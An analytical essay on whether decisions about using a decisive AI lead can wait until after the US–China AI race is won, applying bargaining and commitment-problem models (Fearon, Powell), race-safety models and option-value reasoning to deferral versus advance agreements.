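# Can decisions about using decisive AI capability wait until after the race is won?

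## What winning first and deciding later would involve

The AI race is the competition among companies and governments to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many competitors aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that does most mental work at least as well as a competent person, or superintelligence, which would far surpass people at nearly all of it. Some expect that whoever gets there first will gain power over everyone else. Somebody would have to decide how that power may be used, who shares in it and what its limits are. The parties could settle these terms in an advance agreement, before anyone knows who will win, or they could choose deferral and leave the terms undecided until the race is over.

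The winner might be a company, a state or a coalition of states. Private companies build the leading American systems, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) treats the US government as the actor that matters most. The government could buy the decisive capability from a company that stays independent, or it could form closer ties with the companies. Foreign governments may also assume that the government and the companies are closely linked when they are not. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, hopes for a coalition of democracies. He also counts AI companies among the actors who might abuse a lead, though they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

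### Can AI give anyone a decisive advantage?

Most arguments for racing depend on a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its preferred outcomes on all rivals and keep doing so. According to Mateusz of the research group Convergence Analysis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2014 for advantages that would permit "complete world domination". Having the best model is not enough to meet this definition.

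The fullest case that AI could confer such an advantage is *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Aschenbrenner argues that once AI systems can do AI research, they would speed up the development of their successors, and a small lead would grow into a large one. The leader would then put billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians to work, including on weapons, and make decades of military progress in a few years. To illustrate this gap, Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost at least 20,000.

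Nuclear weapons are the obvious obstacle, since a country that can retaliate with them is hard to coerce. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to remove this obstacle. Better sensors would find submarines, tiny drones would sabotage launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Defenders might adapt too slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the newest class of American missile submarine, which is meant to serve until late in the century. Construction of the first boat began in 2020, and it should be ready in 2031. Amodei is less certain that deterrence would fail, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it.

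Sceptics answer that the attack would have to be nearly perfect. Patell and Guest note that the attacker must find the expected harm from retaliation acceptable, which requires meeting a set of demanding technical conditions. The political scientist James Fearon, whose chapter on the nuclear revolution appears in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that countermeasures could defeat such attacks and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports this argument and another, that espionage would make any lead short-lived.

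Mateusz raises a different doubt. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and the later Iraq war, but in Mateusz's judgement it failed in all three to install the political order it wanted. The definition requires imposing an outcome for good, and destroying an army in 100 hours does not show that a country can do that. The Gulf War, Aschenbrenner's best example, is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

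Nobody can test either view in advance. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is a formal model that assumes the first side to reach AGI dominates the other absolutely and need not fear a second strike, so its results apply only if that is true. But the belief that a rival will gain such an advantage may matter as much as whether it does. Patell and Guest warn that a government that expects this might attack to prevent it, even if the advantage would never have materialised.

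### The case for deferral

The most direct argument for winning first is that losing would be worse than winning without a plan. Aschenbrenner imagines a dictator whose robotic police and army obey perfectly, removing the threat of the coups and uprisings that ended past dictatorships. Amodei fears a "global totalitarian dictatorship" and lists the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might build one. If that is the alternative, negotiating over the gains from winning would use up time needed for the race.

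Aschenbrenner adds that an early agreement would not hold. Arms control in the 1980s was stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so one that cheated by building more would have gained little. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a side that cheats to get one wins outright, and both sides know it. This is a serious objection to advance agreements, and it is stronger the more decisive one expects the advantage to be.

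A lead also gives the leader time to be careful. Aschenbrenner argues that a leader only two months ahead would have no margin for safety and would rush, while one two years ahead could stop for six months at a dangerous point and make sure its systems were under control. Amodei would deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, to create a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully.

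Another argument for waiting is that nobody knows what these systems will be able to do, or what rules will suit them, so terms fixed today could bind a future that nobody understood when setting them. Amodei reports from Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety policy that it is easy to draw lines that "turn out to be silly in retrospect". Aschenbrenner wants democracies to win partly because "I don't know what the right values are", and he trusts free societies to correct their mistakes. This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, which are what Amodei had in mind. It is weaker against broad terms, such as a promise not to attack, because their meaning does not depend on how the technology turns out.

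None of the leading proponents defers every decision. Aschenbrenner outlines a bargain but would not offer it until it is clear that the United States will win decisively. The United States would then promise China and other adversaries not to interfere in their affairs and offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept limits on the spread of the technology and common safety rules. His precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, backed by American military power. He acknowledges that superintelligence would also let the winners crush dissent at home, and that "it will be difficult for anyone to resist the terrible temptation" to do so. His response is to hope that Americans will follow the wisdom of the framers of their constitution.

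Amodei's emphasis has shifted. In a 2024 essay, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), he hoped that democracies could turn an AI lead into a durable advantage and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position at the end of the Cold War. In 2026 he still wants a democratic coalition strong enough to contain autocracies, but he also warns that democratic governments could abuse AI and asks for limits on them now. He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether, and would support new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment. He would therefore leave the settlement with rivals until the lead is secure, but set limits at home before then.

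The US government has published the least about what would happen after the race is won. The introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) places the country in "a race to achieve global dominance" and compares it to the space race. According to the plan, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. President Trump expressed a similar attitude in 2026, in a line quoted by Rendall and colleagues: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The official summary of the plan adds the aim of turning the American lead into an "enduring global alliance". The plan's thirty policy headings cover subjects from power grids to export controls, but none concerns limits on how the United States would use a decisive lead over other countries.

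### What the winner would have to decide

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks supporters of racing what they would do after winning. Suppose the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China, and China's leaders, seeing that it can be done, declare an emergency and start a crash programme. In Gwern's account, the United States could then cripple the Chinese programme by hacking, bomb it, buy China off by licensing the technology to it, or enjoy the economic growth until the rival systems arrive. Gwern doubts that governments would choose any of the drastic options when an easier stopgap is available, in which case the lead would expire and the winner would have gained little. Gwern argues that asking the AGI for a better idea would not help if the only workable ideas are ones the government has already refused to carry out. Gwern adds that the people who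 urge a race will probably not be the ones who decide what to do with the victory.

Aschenbrenner's bargain is a partial answer because it specifies what the winner would offer, but it doesn't cover what happens if China refuses. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, think that a military victory could last only if the winner threatened its rival with annihilation, or conquered it, destroyed its capacity for AI research and monitored it permanently. They argue that if victory means this, its supporters owe the public an open debate about it.

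The matter breaks up into several decisions, and they do not all come due at once.

The most urgent decision is whether to use the capability against rivals, because the winner can do so only while its lead lasts. If it delays until the lead is gone, it has in effect decided not to.

Who controls the capability within the winning country or company matters as much as which country wins. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Whoever is in charge when the race is won will control the systems unless someone has arranged otherwise.

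Sharing the gains looks easier to postpone because most of the wealth would come later, but proponents would also offer a share in exchange for rivals' consent. Amodei's 2024 plan, as Mateusz quotes it, would extend the benefits to more and more countries in exchange for their support of the coalition's strategy. If the winner can give or withhold a share, it has power over those who want one.

The argument for delay is strongest for the last group of questions, those about humanity's long-run future. Even Barnett and Scher (2025), who consider an American race to superintelligence unacceptably dangerous, write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that one goal of any such project should be to stabilize the world and allow careful reflection on where humanity should go. They list how to avoid permanent authoritarian rule among the unanswered questions. To keep the long-run questions open,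 the winner must decide some of the nearer ones well and soon.

### Why the race has no clear end

Waiting until "after the race" to decide assumes that the race will have a recognisable end. The space race ended when astronauts landed on the Moon. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no such endpoint, because capabilities keep accumulating and knowledge leaks from the leader to those behind. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, but kept its methods secret. The release still showed that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model. Anthropic has documented campaigns in which three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models, in order to train their own systems on the answers.

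Leads do sometimes last. Arbel and Tokson concede that a few producers have kept theirs for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, where success depends on factories and hard-won manufacturing skill, and that AI which improves itself could compound an advantage. They doubt that it will, because returns to research usually diminish and because chips and electricity would limit the pace. That doubt deserves less weight now than it did a year or two ago. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the early stages of such a feedback loop are arguably already visible in the use of AI coding agents to build new AI. If the loop runs fast enough, the race might come to a sudden end after all.

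What winning would involve also depends on which race one means. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five between the United States and China. The countries compete to build the best models, to bring AI into their armed forces and intelligence services, to spread it through their economies, and to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres and standards. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both should want to avoid. A country could have the best models and still be behind in using AI in its factories. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, measured victory by market share and would have counted it as a win if 80 percent of the world used American technology. Winning by that measure would not give anyone a decisive strategic advantage.

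The proponents' finish lines differ accordingly. Aschenbrenner's deal comes when American victory is clear but not yet complete, and he expects rivals to be strongly tempted to disable the leader's computers at about that time. Amodei waits for the democracies to achieve predominance. President Trump, in the foreword to the Action Plan, wants the United States to "achieve and maintain" unchallenged dominance, a goal with no end date. With no agreed signal, the leader would announce when the time for decisions had come, and it could always cite a close rival as a reason to wait longer.

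At the end of 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose order changes often. The best Chinese models trail by some months, about the gap that Kahl and Mitre describe. China is further behind in chips, and Amodei estimated that it was several years behind in making advanced ones in quantity. Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence. A lead of some months is much shorter than the two years Aschenbrenner wanted for safety, though he also thought that a lead of only months could be decisive once AI research accelerates.

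### Three tests for deferral

An everyday case shows what deciding later requires. Ana and Ben are nurses on the same ward, and both have applied to be its manager. The manager draws up the rota, and neither of them likes working weekends. Instead of arguing about it now, they agree that whoever gets the job will divide the weekends fairly. Ana gets the job. Whether waiting was wise depends on three things.

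1. Is the choice still open? If the hospital fixed the rota for the year while the two were competing, Ana has nothing left to decide.
2. Does Ana still want to make it as promised? She can now give herself every weekend off, and may have found reasons why a manager should.
3. Can Ben still hold her to it? He might appeal to the hospital's director or threaten to leave. If he can do neither, he depends on her goodwill.

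The same three tests apply to a company, state or coalition that wins the AI race: whether the choice is still open after victory, whether whoever then holds it still wants to make it as promised, and whether others can still enforce the promise. Deferral can succeed if the choice is open and either the winner is willing to keep its promise or others can make it do so. A decisive strategic advantage, by definition, removes most of the rivals' means of enforcement, so deferral then depends almost entirely on the winner's willingness, unless people or institutions on its own side can hold it to its word.

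Four terms describe what can happen in between. A power shift is a change in relative strength between when a promise is made and when it falls due, as when Ana became Ben's boss after they had made their pact as equals. A commitment problem arises when both sides want a deal but know that one of them will later gain by breaking it, so the deal fails. Option value is what the parties gain by keeping a choice open until they know more, as Ana and Ben would if half the ward's staff were about to change. Lock-in means that a decision or a distribution of power can no longer be reversed in practice. It could happen on the ward if everyone arranged their childcare around Ana's first rota. An agreement made too early could also cause it, if the terms were bad and nobody had kept the right to revise them.

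## Bargaining models: why a future winner's promise is hard to believe

Ana was Ben's equal when she made her promise, but she would be his boss when she had to keep it. Political scientists have long studied the same problem between states because it helps explain why governments sometimes fight even when they agree about which of them is stronger. Fighting destroys things that both sides could have shared, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer to war. One explanation for why they fail to reach it is that a state that expects to grow stronger cannot make a believable promise about how it will behave afterwards.

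### The model step by step

James Fearon set out the standard model in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In each of infinitely many periods, a rising state and a declining state divide a pie worth 1, which stands for whatever they dispute, such as territory or influence. The rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts what is left or goes to war. Whoever wins the war takes every later pie, and each side suffers a one-off loss from fighting. There are no secrets or misunderstandings, and neither side's aims ever change.

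Both states care somewhat less about the future than about the present. With a discount factor of 0.9, next period's pie is worth 0.9 today, the one after is worth 0.81, and the endless stream of pies is worth 10 in total. Suppose war costs each side 1, and the rising state has a 0.5 chance of winning a war today and a 0.55 chance from the next period on.

1. If it fights now, it has an even chance of getting the whole stream, minus the cost of war: 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.
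2. If it waits, a war next period would be worth 0.45 × 10 − 1 = 3.5. The rising state will then leave it exactly that much, because offering less would start a war and there is no reason to offer more.
3. To keep the peace today, the rising state can give up the whole of today's pie, worth 1. It cannot hand over later pies in advance.
4. Peace is therefore worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15. That is better than 4, so a deal holds.

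Suppose instead that the rising state's chance of winning jumps to 0.99. A later war would then have a negative expected payoff for the declining state, so it would accept a share of zero and the rising state would take everything. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to the declining state, and it fights. With these numbers, the deal fails once the later chance passes about 0.57. Fearon's general condition for war is δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where δ is the discount factor, p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, and c is the declining state's cost of war.

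The war leaves both states worse off, because each gets 4 instead of the 5 it would get from a permanent even split. The rising state would gladly promise that split today, but the declining state knows that its rival could take everything tomorrow without a fight. The declining state goes to war because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. Fearon stresses that it need not expect an attack.

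In terms of the three tests, the choice stays open, since the states divide the pie again in every period. But enforcement disappears, because the declining state can restrain the rising one only by threatening war, and at odds of 99 to 1 that threat is weak. On willingness, Fearon assumes that the rising state always takes as much as it can get. A real winner might prefer to keep its word, but its rival's future would depend on that preference.

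Fearon's rising state also makes all the offers, so it keeps everything saved by avoiding war. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out the most that a rising side could believably promise. The rising side will never settle for less than it could get by fighting later, but it could in principle give away everything above that. If its later chance of winning is p, fighting then would be worth 10p − 1 to it, and the declining side could get up to 1 + 0.9 × (10 − (10p − 1)).

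| Rising side's later chance of winning | Declining side's payoff from fighting now | Most it gets from peace if the rising side makes the offers (Fearon) | Most the rising side can believably promise (Powell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 4 | 4.15 | 5.95 |
| 0.70 | 4 | 2.80 | 4.60 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.99 |

At 0.70, peace depends on whether the stronger side has to share what peace saves. Above about 0.77, no way of bargaining can make the deal hold. Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails when the power shift within one period is larger than the surplus. The surplus is what remains of the total after each side gets a guaranteed share that it values as much as its gamble on winning. Here each side's gamble is worth 4, leaving a surplus of 2. A jump to 0.99 makes the rising side's gamble worth about 4 more in today's terms, twice the surplus.

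The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If the rising side's chance of winning a war grows from 0.5 to 0.99 in ten equal steps, the declining side never does better by fighting, even when the rising side takes all it can. But peace holds because the rising side makes large concessions early. It has to leave its rival about 84 percent of the first pie and 79 percent of the second, and by the end it leaves nothing. A slow shift allows concessions in advance, but it does not make a promise of later generosity any easier to believe.

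Peace can also last because war would be too destructive. If war did more than 4 in damage to the declining side, instead of 1, that side would do better to accept even the jump to 0.99, though it would then get at most the first pie and nothing afterwards. Nuclear powers may be in this position, so a peaceful end to the AI race would not prove that the winner's promises had been credible.

### Would a rival strike first?

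A decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case of this model. The winner's chance of prevailing in any later conflict rises to nearly 1, perhaps within months, and the loser can no longer punish a broken promise. By Fearon's reasoning, China would put little trust in the bargain Aschenbrenner proposes, and it would receive the offer just when it had its last chance to act.

Fearon finds similar reasoning in Berlin in 1914. German leaders feared that growing military power would let Russia push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint there, but Fearon thinks such a deal was "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". He believes this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, though not that it caused the war by itself.

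Such wars may be rare. In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) suggests that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to cause war in this way, though he admits that realistic numbers are hard to find for such a simple model. If AI compressed decades of military progress into a few years, as Aschenbrenner expects, this reassurance would no longer apply.

Writers on AI disagree about how likely preventive action is. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument and finds a significant risk of war before any state reaches superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a country could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, if it could hide its progress, or if its rivals thought they might win. They doubt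 that rivals would be ignorant, since the usual reason for racing is that the rivals are racing too. They also doubt that anyone could hide a project that needs so much energy and so many chips. The remaining possibility is a race close enough that rivals still think they might win.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy examines the theory that great powers will sabotage any rival that tries to build superintelligence alone. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States succeeds. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it will set American AI back by at least six months, by means that could range from cyberattacks and cut cables to missile strikes. If that happens, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down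 rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The first two alone imply a 42 percent chance of sabotage that delays the United States by at least six months, whether or not it then backs down.

Delaney lists strong reasons for China to hold back from sabotage. It would fear escalation, it might hope to catch up by stealing the leader's models, and no clear line separates an ordinary AI project from an intolerable one. Influential people in China also seem more sceptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence. But distrust could push China towards sabotage. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do before victory that would bind it afterwards, when international pressure would no longer work. The percentages are one researcher's judgement, and another could reasonably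 halve them. Even then, offering rivals only a promise would carry a substantial risk of sabotage.

### The same problem inside the winning country

No authority above states can enforce deals between them, but a country's courts and elections might let its citizens hold the winner to promises that foreign rivals could not enforce. However, whoever controls the state also controls much of the system for enforcing promises.

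The economist Daron Acemoglu made this the basis of a general argument in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). He argued that political bargains can fail even when everyone would gain from them, because nobody can enforce a contract against the holder of state power. Ronald Coase had argued that people with clear rights and enforceable contracts will bargain their way to an arrangement that wastes nothing, whoever holds the rights at the start. In politics, such a bargain might pay a bad ruler to step aside. But if the ruler steps aside first, the new government has no reason to go on paying, and if the citizens pay first, the ruler can keep the money and stay.

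Powell treats an example from Acemoglu and James Robinson as a case of the same mechanism as preventive war. A rich elite and a poor majority compete to govern a country. During an economic crisis the rich have little to lose from a coup, so a government of the poor would like to buy them off with low taxes. One period of low taxes is not enough, and the rich know that taxes will rise again once the crisis has passed and they can no longer threaten a coup. They therefore seize power while they can. When the rich are in power during a crisis, they fear a revolution and may give the poor the vote. This is more convincing than a promise of good treatment because it gives the poor power of their own.

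Powell thinks the best direct evidence for the mechanism comes from party politics. Rui de Figueiredo's model predicts that a party that seldom holds office will entrench its policies when it does, even at some disadvantage to itself, because it expects its opponents to overturn them. De Figueiredo found that fiscal conservatives in American states were more likely to propose a line-item veto, the power to strike out single items of spending, when their hold on the legislature was weak. The stakes are tiny compared with control of superintelligence, but these politicians acted as the theory predicts, fixing the rules while they had power because they didn't trust their successors to be generous.

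Katzke and Futerman see a similar danger in a successful American AI project, and conclude that a race meant to defend liberal democracy could end it. If a system can defeat foreign armies, the company, project leader or security officials who control it will also have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. A coup would become far easier, and democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people. Katzke and Futerman add that racing makes this worse, because a fast and secret project allows little public oversight.

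AI that could defeat foreign armies would not necessarily let the people who control it dominate their fellow citizens. Several companies might have comparable systems, or the systems might refuse illegal orders, as Katzke and Futerman would want. But someone would have to arrange such safeguards before victory, since the people in control afterwards would have little reason to create them. This supports Amodei's call for limits at home before the race is won.

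### What the stakes do to safety

A promise about the use of victory also matters during the race, because competitors take greater risks when they expect more from winning and worse from losing. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can gain speed by skimping on safety. In the model, a disaster can become more likely with more teams or with more enmity, meaning that each team minds a rival's victory more. The effect is greatest when taking risks matters more than skill. A believable promise to share would reduce enmity in this sense.

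The RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show how this could change the character of a race. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated programme. The winner gets A, the loser gets B, and if either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. Suppose A is 10, B is 0 and c is 1, and a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent. Accelerating then gains it 0.2 × 10 = 2 and loses it 1, so each accelerates whatever the other does. Both end up worse off than if both had held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

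If the winner instead hands over 3 of its 10, A is 7 and B is 3. Accelerating then gains a country only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than the cost. If each country trusts the other to hold back, neither has a reason to accelerate. But the transfer changes behaviour during the race only if both countries believe at that point that the winner will make it, and the winner will still be tempted to keep all 10.

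Katzke and Futerman think a race is already so dangerous that informed states would rather hold back together than win alone, which would leave trust as the obstacle. But they also show how easily a state could decide to race. For example, the United States might see a 10 percent chance that its own project would destroy humanity, and a 20 percent chance that China would go ahead if America did not. If American leaders regarded Chinese domination as no better than extinction, they would race. If a credible promise made defeat less than half as bad as extinction, and China could keep its systems under control, the same probabilities would favour restraint.

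Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model when two countries would pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. A country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that lowers both sides' payoffs by C, while a country that pauses is slower but safe, and may still win. By their formulas, a joint pause between evenly matched countries that are fairly sure what building superintelligence takes is stable when C is at least 1.6. If the winner leaves the loser 0.3, W falls to 0.7 and the threshold drops to 0.8. Sharing therefore makes a pause attractive even to governments that consider a catastrophe only half as bad.

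The same formulas can test the claim that a lead allows more caution. Let W be 1 and C be 2, so a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good.

- When the countries are level, a joint pause is stable if they trust each other, and it removes the risk of catastrophe.
- When the leader would win 73 percent of the time on equal terms, the laggard races even if the leader pauses. The leader then races too, and the risk is 15 percent.
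- When the leader would win 95 percent of the time, it pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard still races and sometimes wins, which leaves a risk of just under 3 percent.

The laggard races because it has little hope otherwise, and because its recklessness leads to catastrophe only in the unlikely event that it wins. So a large lead does result in more care in this model, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei hope, but a modest lead can be worse than none. Sharing helps here too. With W at 0.7, a joint pause becomes stable again for the leader with a 73 percent chance.

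These figures assume a simple choice between racing and pausing, and they depend on a level of danger that real governments would have to guess. The model also leaves out sabotage. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival that still hopes to win has less reason to attack, but that the race is then too close to leave the leader time for safety. A lead long enough to allow a six-month delay is also long enough to make a rival lose hope of catching up. Proponents of a lead would therefore have to protect it from attack as well as use it carefully.

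### When a promise could hold

The standard bargaining model leaves out the possibility that a state whose growing strength frightens its rivals could agree to limit that growth. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, adds this option and proves that war never occurs when the two sides can bargain freely over the sources of their future power. This is because the rising side can give up enough of its strength to make its promise believable, however large or fast the coming shift.

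States have agreed to limit their own power before. In 1922, when the United States was on course to build the world's most powerful fleet, it agreed with Britain, Japan and others to limit their navies. The treaty involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In the 1950s France and Germany put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, partly so that neither could secretly prepare for war. Chadefaux thinks such bargains are more common than they look, because states often hold back quietly to avoid alarming others.

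Chadefaux also explains where the method fails, and most of the difficulties apply to AI. Some capabilities do not come in small pieces. A country either has its first nuclear weapon or does not, and building a system that can automate AI research may be a similar threshold. Knowledge is hard to hand back. A country that weakens itself to reassure one rival also becomes weaker against others. When the same thing provides both wealth and military strength, as AI would, giving up the strength also means giving up the wealth. Domestic opinion can also be an obstacle, as in 1930, when an assassin tried to kill the Japanese prime minister after he signed a further naval treaty.

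A leader could instead help its rival to catch up a little. *IAEA Solution* (2022) models a leader that shares some of its technology in return for restraint in the most dangerous work. This can work in some cases where paying the rival would not, though sometimes only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. Like Chadefaux's remedy, the sharing has to begin while the rival can still refuse. The model therefore favours agreeing on terms in advance over leaving them until afterwards.

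A more direct defence of deferral relies on reputation and repeated dealings. Two parties that expect to deal with each other indefinitely can often cooperate, because each can punish the other for cheating. Powell notes that his condition for breakdown can never hold in a game that repeats unchanged. But in the AI race, the game changes. Fearon compares such cases to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to live as neighbours, neither can rely on punishing a betrayal, because the betrayal would kill him.

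In one version of Abraham and colleagues' model, the countries keep dealing with each other until artificial general intelligence arrives, and earn smaller returns from AI along the way. In the earlier example, before any sharing, accelerating brought a net gain of 1. With that gain and a 10 percent chance of arrival in each round, restraint is stable if it earns at least about 0.11 more per round than accelerating. With a 50 percent chance, it must earn at least 1 more. Repeated dealings therefore do less to restrain the competitors as artificial general intelligence gets closer.

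A winner might still care what others think, because it would want its allies' cooperation and its citizens' consent. Delaney points out that crushing China could also reduce the winner's trade and divert resources from rapid growth at home. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that lets the winner prevail from an overwhelming one that lets it prevail with almost no loss to itself. With the lesser advantage, the winner may lose less by keeping a promise than by breaking it. This is probably the best reason to think a winner would remain willing to keep its promise, but it weakens as the advantage grows.

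Gradual change would do more to make a promise believable. As in the ten-step example, if power shifts slowly, the stronger side can make its concessions in stages and the weaker side can respond at each step. But the race would also matter less in that case. Katzke and Futerman argue that slow progress would be unlikely to produce a decisive advantage, because rivals could keep up or intervene.

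Finally, the competitors may not know which of them is the rising side. *Racing to the precipice* finds that the danger increases as teams learn more about one another's progress. In Roussel and colleagues' model, doubling the uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires lowers the threshold for a joint pause between equals from 1.6 to about 0.8, the same reduction as a promise to share 0.3. A government unsure of winning also has a reason to want good terms for the loser, and the case for agreeing early starts from this.

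Uncertainty about who will win encourages bargaining only if both sides feel it. Fearon recounts that before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. The Russians saw no need for serious concessions, and Japan could not prove its strength without revealing its plans. Two governments that are each confident of winning the AI race would likewise have little reason to bargain.

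## Decision models: what waiting is worth and what agreeing early is worth

Governments that do not know who will win the AI race have a reason to bargain early. But they also do not know what the winning systems will be able to do, which is a reason to wait until they know more. Economists have ways to estimate the value of both waiting and agreeing early.

### What a delay is worth

Two papers set out the case for waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied projects with uncertain environmental costs. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Suppose such a road is worth 60, and the forest in its way will prove to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal odds. Planners who go by averages compare the road's 60 with the forest's average value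 of 50 and build the road. If they wait until they know the forest's value, they can keep it if it is worth 100 and build if it is worth nothing, which gives them 80 on average. Waiting gains them 20, so they should wait unless the delay costs more than that.

This gain is the option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it as E[max] − max[E], which is the average result of choosing after learning the facts, minus the result of the best choice made on averages alone. It is never negative, because planners who learn nothing useful can still do what they would have done without waiting. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since Henry proved that even planners who are indifferent to risk make irreversible decisions too often if they go by averages.

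Fisher stresses that the planners must learn something by waiting and must still be free to choose afterward. They keep that freedom because the forest stays intact while they wait. In the AI race, competitors keep building while the decision is deferred, and one of them may end up able to choose for everyone, so deferral could take away the others' freedom to choose later.

In a stylised example, the parties must choose between two policies for the winning AI, such as sharing it widely or keeping it under tight control. Each policy is right in one of two possible states of the world, and the first has a 60 percent chance of being right. The right policy is worth 100 to everyone affected, and the wrong one is worth 0.

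1. If the parties decide now, they pick the first policy and get 60 on average.
2. If they wait, learn which policy is right and can still choose it, they get 100.
3. If they wait and the choice does not survive, the winner does as it likes. Suppose that is worth 10 to everyone affected.
4. If s is the chance that the choice survives, waiting is worth 100s + 10(1 − s). That beats 60 only if s is greater than 5/9, or about 56 percent.

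The threshold moves when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Chance of survival above which waiting is better |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| The odds on the two policies are even | 44% |
| The winner's own choice is worth 40 instead of 10 | 33% |
| Waiting points to the right policy only 80 percent of the time | 71% |
| A wrong early decision has a 50 percent chance of full correction later | 78% |

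Supporters of deferral could fairly say that the third row describes their position. If a democratic winner would do tolerably well even without keeping its promises, waiting is a good bet at much lower odds. The last row favours early agreement, because parties lose less by setting terms now if they can correct them later.

The chance of survival depends on the three tests. Suppose the choice has a 90 percent chance of staying open, the winner has a 50 percent chance of remaining willing, and others have a 20 percent chance of forcing an unwilling winner. The chance of survival is 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 54 percent, just short of the threshold. If a decisive strategic advantage leaves others no chance of forcing the winner, the chance of survival falls to 45 percent, and the chance that the winner remains willing would have to rise to about 62 percent to make waiting worthwhile. These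 numbers are invented, but anyone who favours deferral has to believe some set of numbers that meets the threshold.

### A deal as insurance

Uncertainty about who will win, however, is a reason to agree early. Two rivals can insure each other against losing the race only while either might lose, just as homeowners can insure a house against lightning only before lightning strikes it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) models such a deal between the United States and China. Forethought is a research group that studies how society might handle a rapid transition to advanced AI.

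In the model, one of the two countries will gain a decisive strategic advantage unless they agree to share. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each country has logarithmic utility, so it values every tenfold increase in resources equally. On this scale, 10,000 units are worth 4 and a single unit is worth 0.

With even odds, racing is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 to each country. A guaranteed 100 units is also worth 2, so each would accept anything above 100 instead of racing. Together they need only 200 of the 10,000 units, which leaves a surplus of 9,800. Both would therefore prefer any split between 1:99 and 99:1 to racing.

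More generally, a country with a chance p of winning needs 10^(4p) units. The surplus is therefore 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p)), and it falls as one side pulls ahead.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least the other side accepts | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60.2% |
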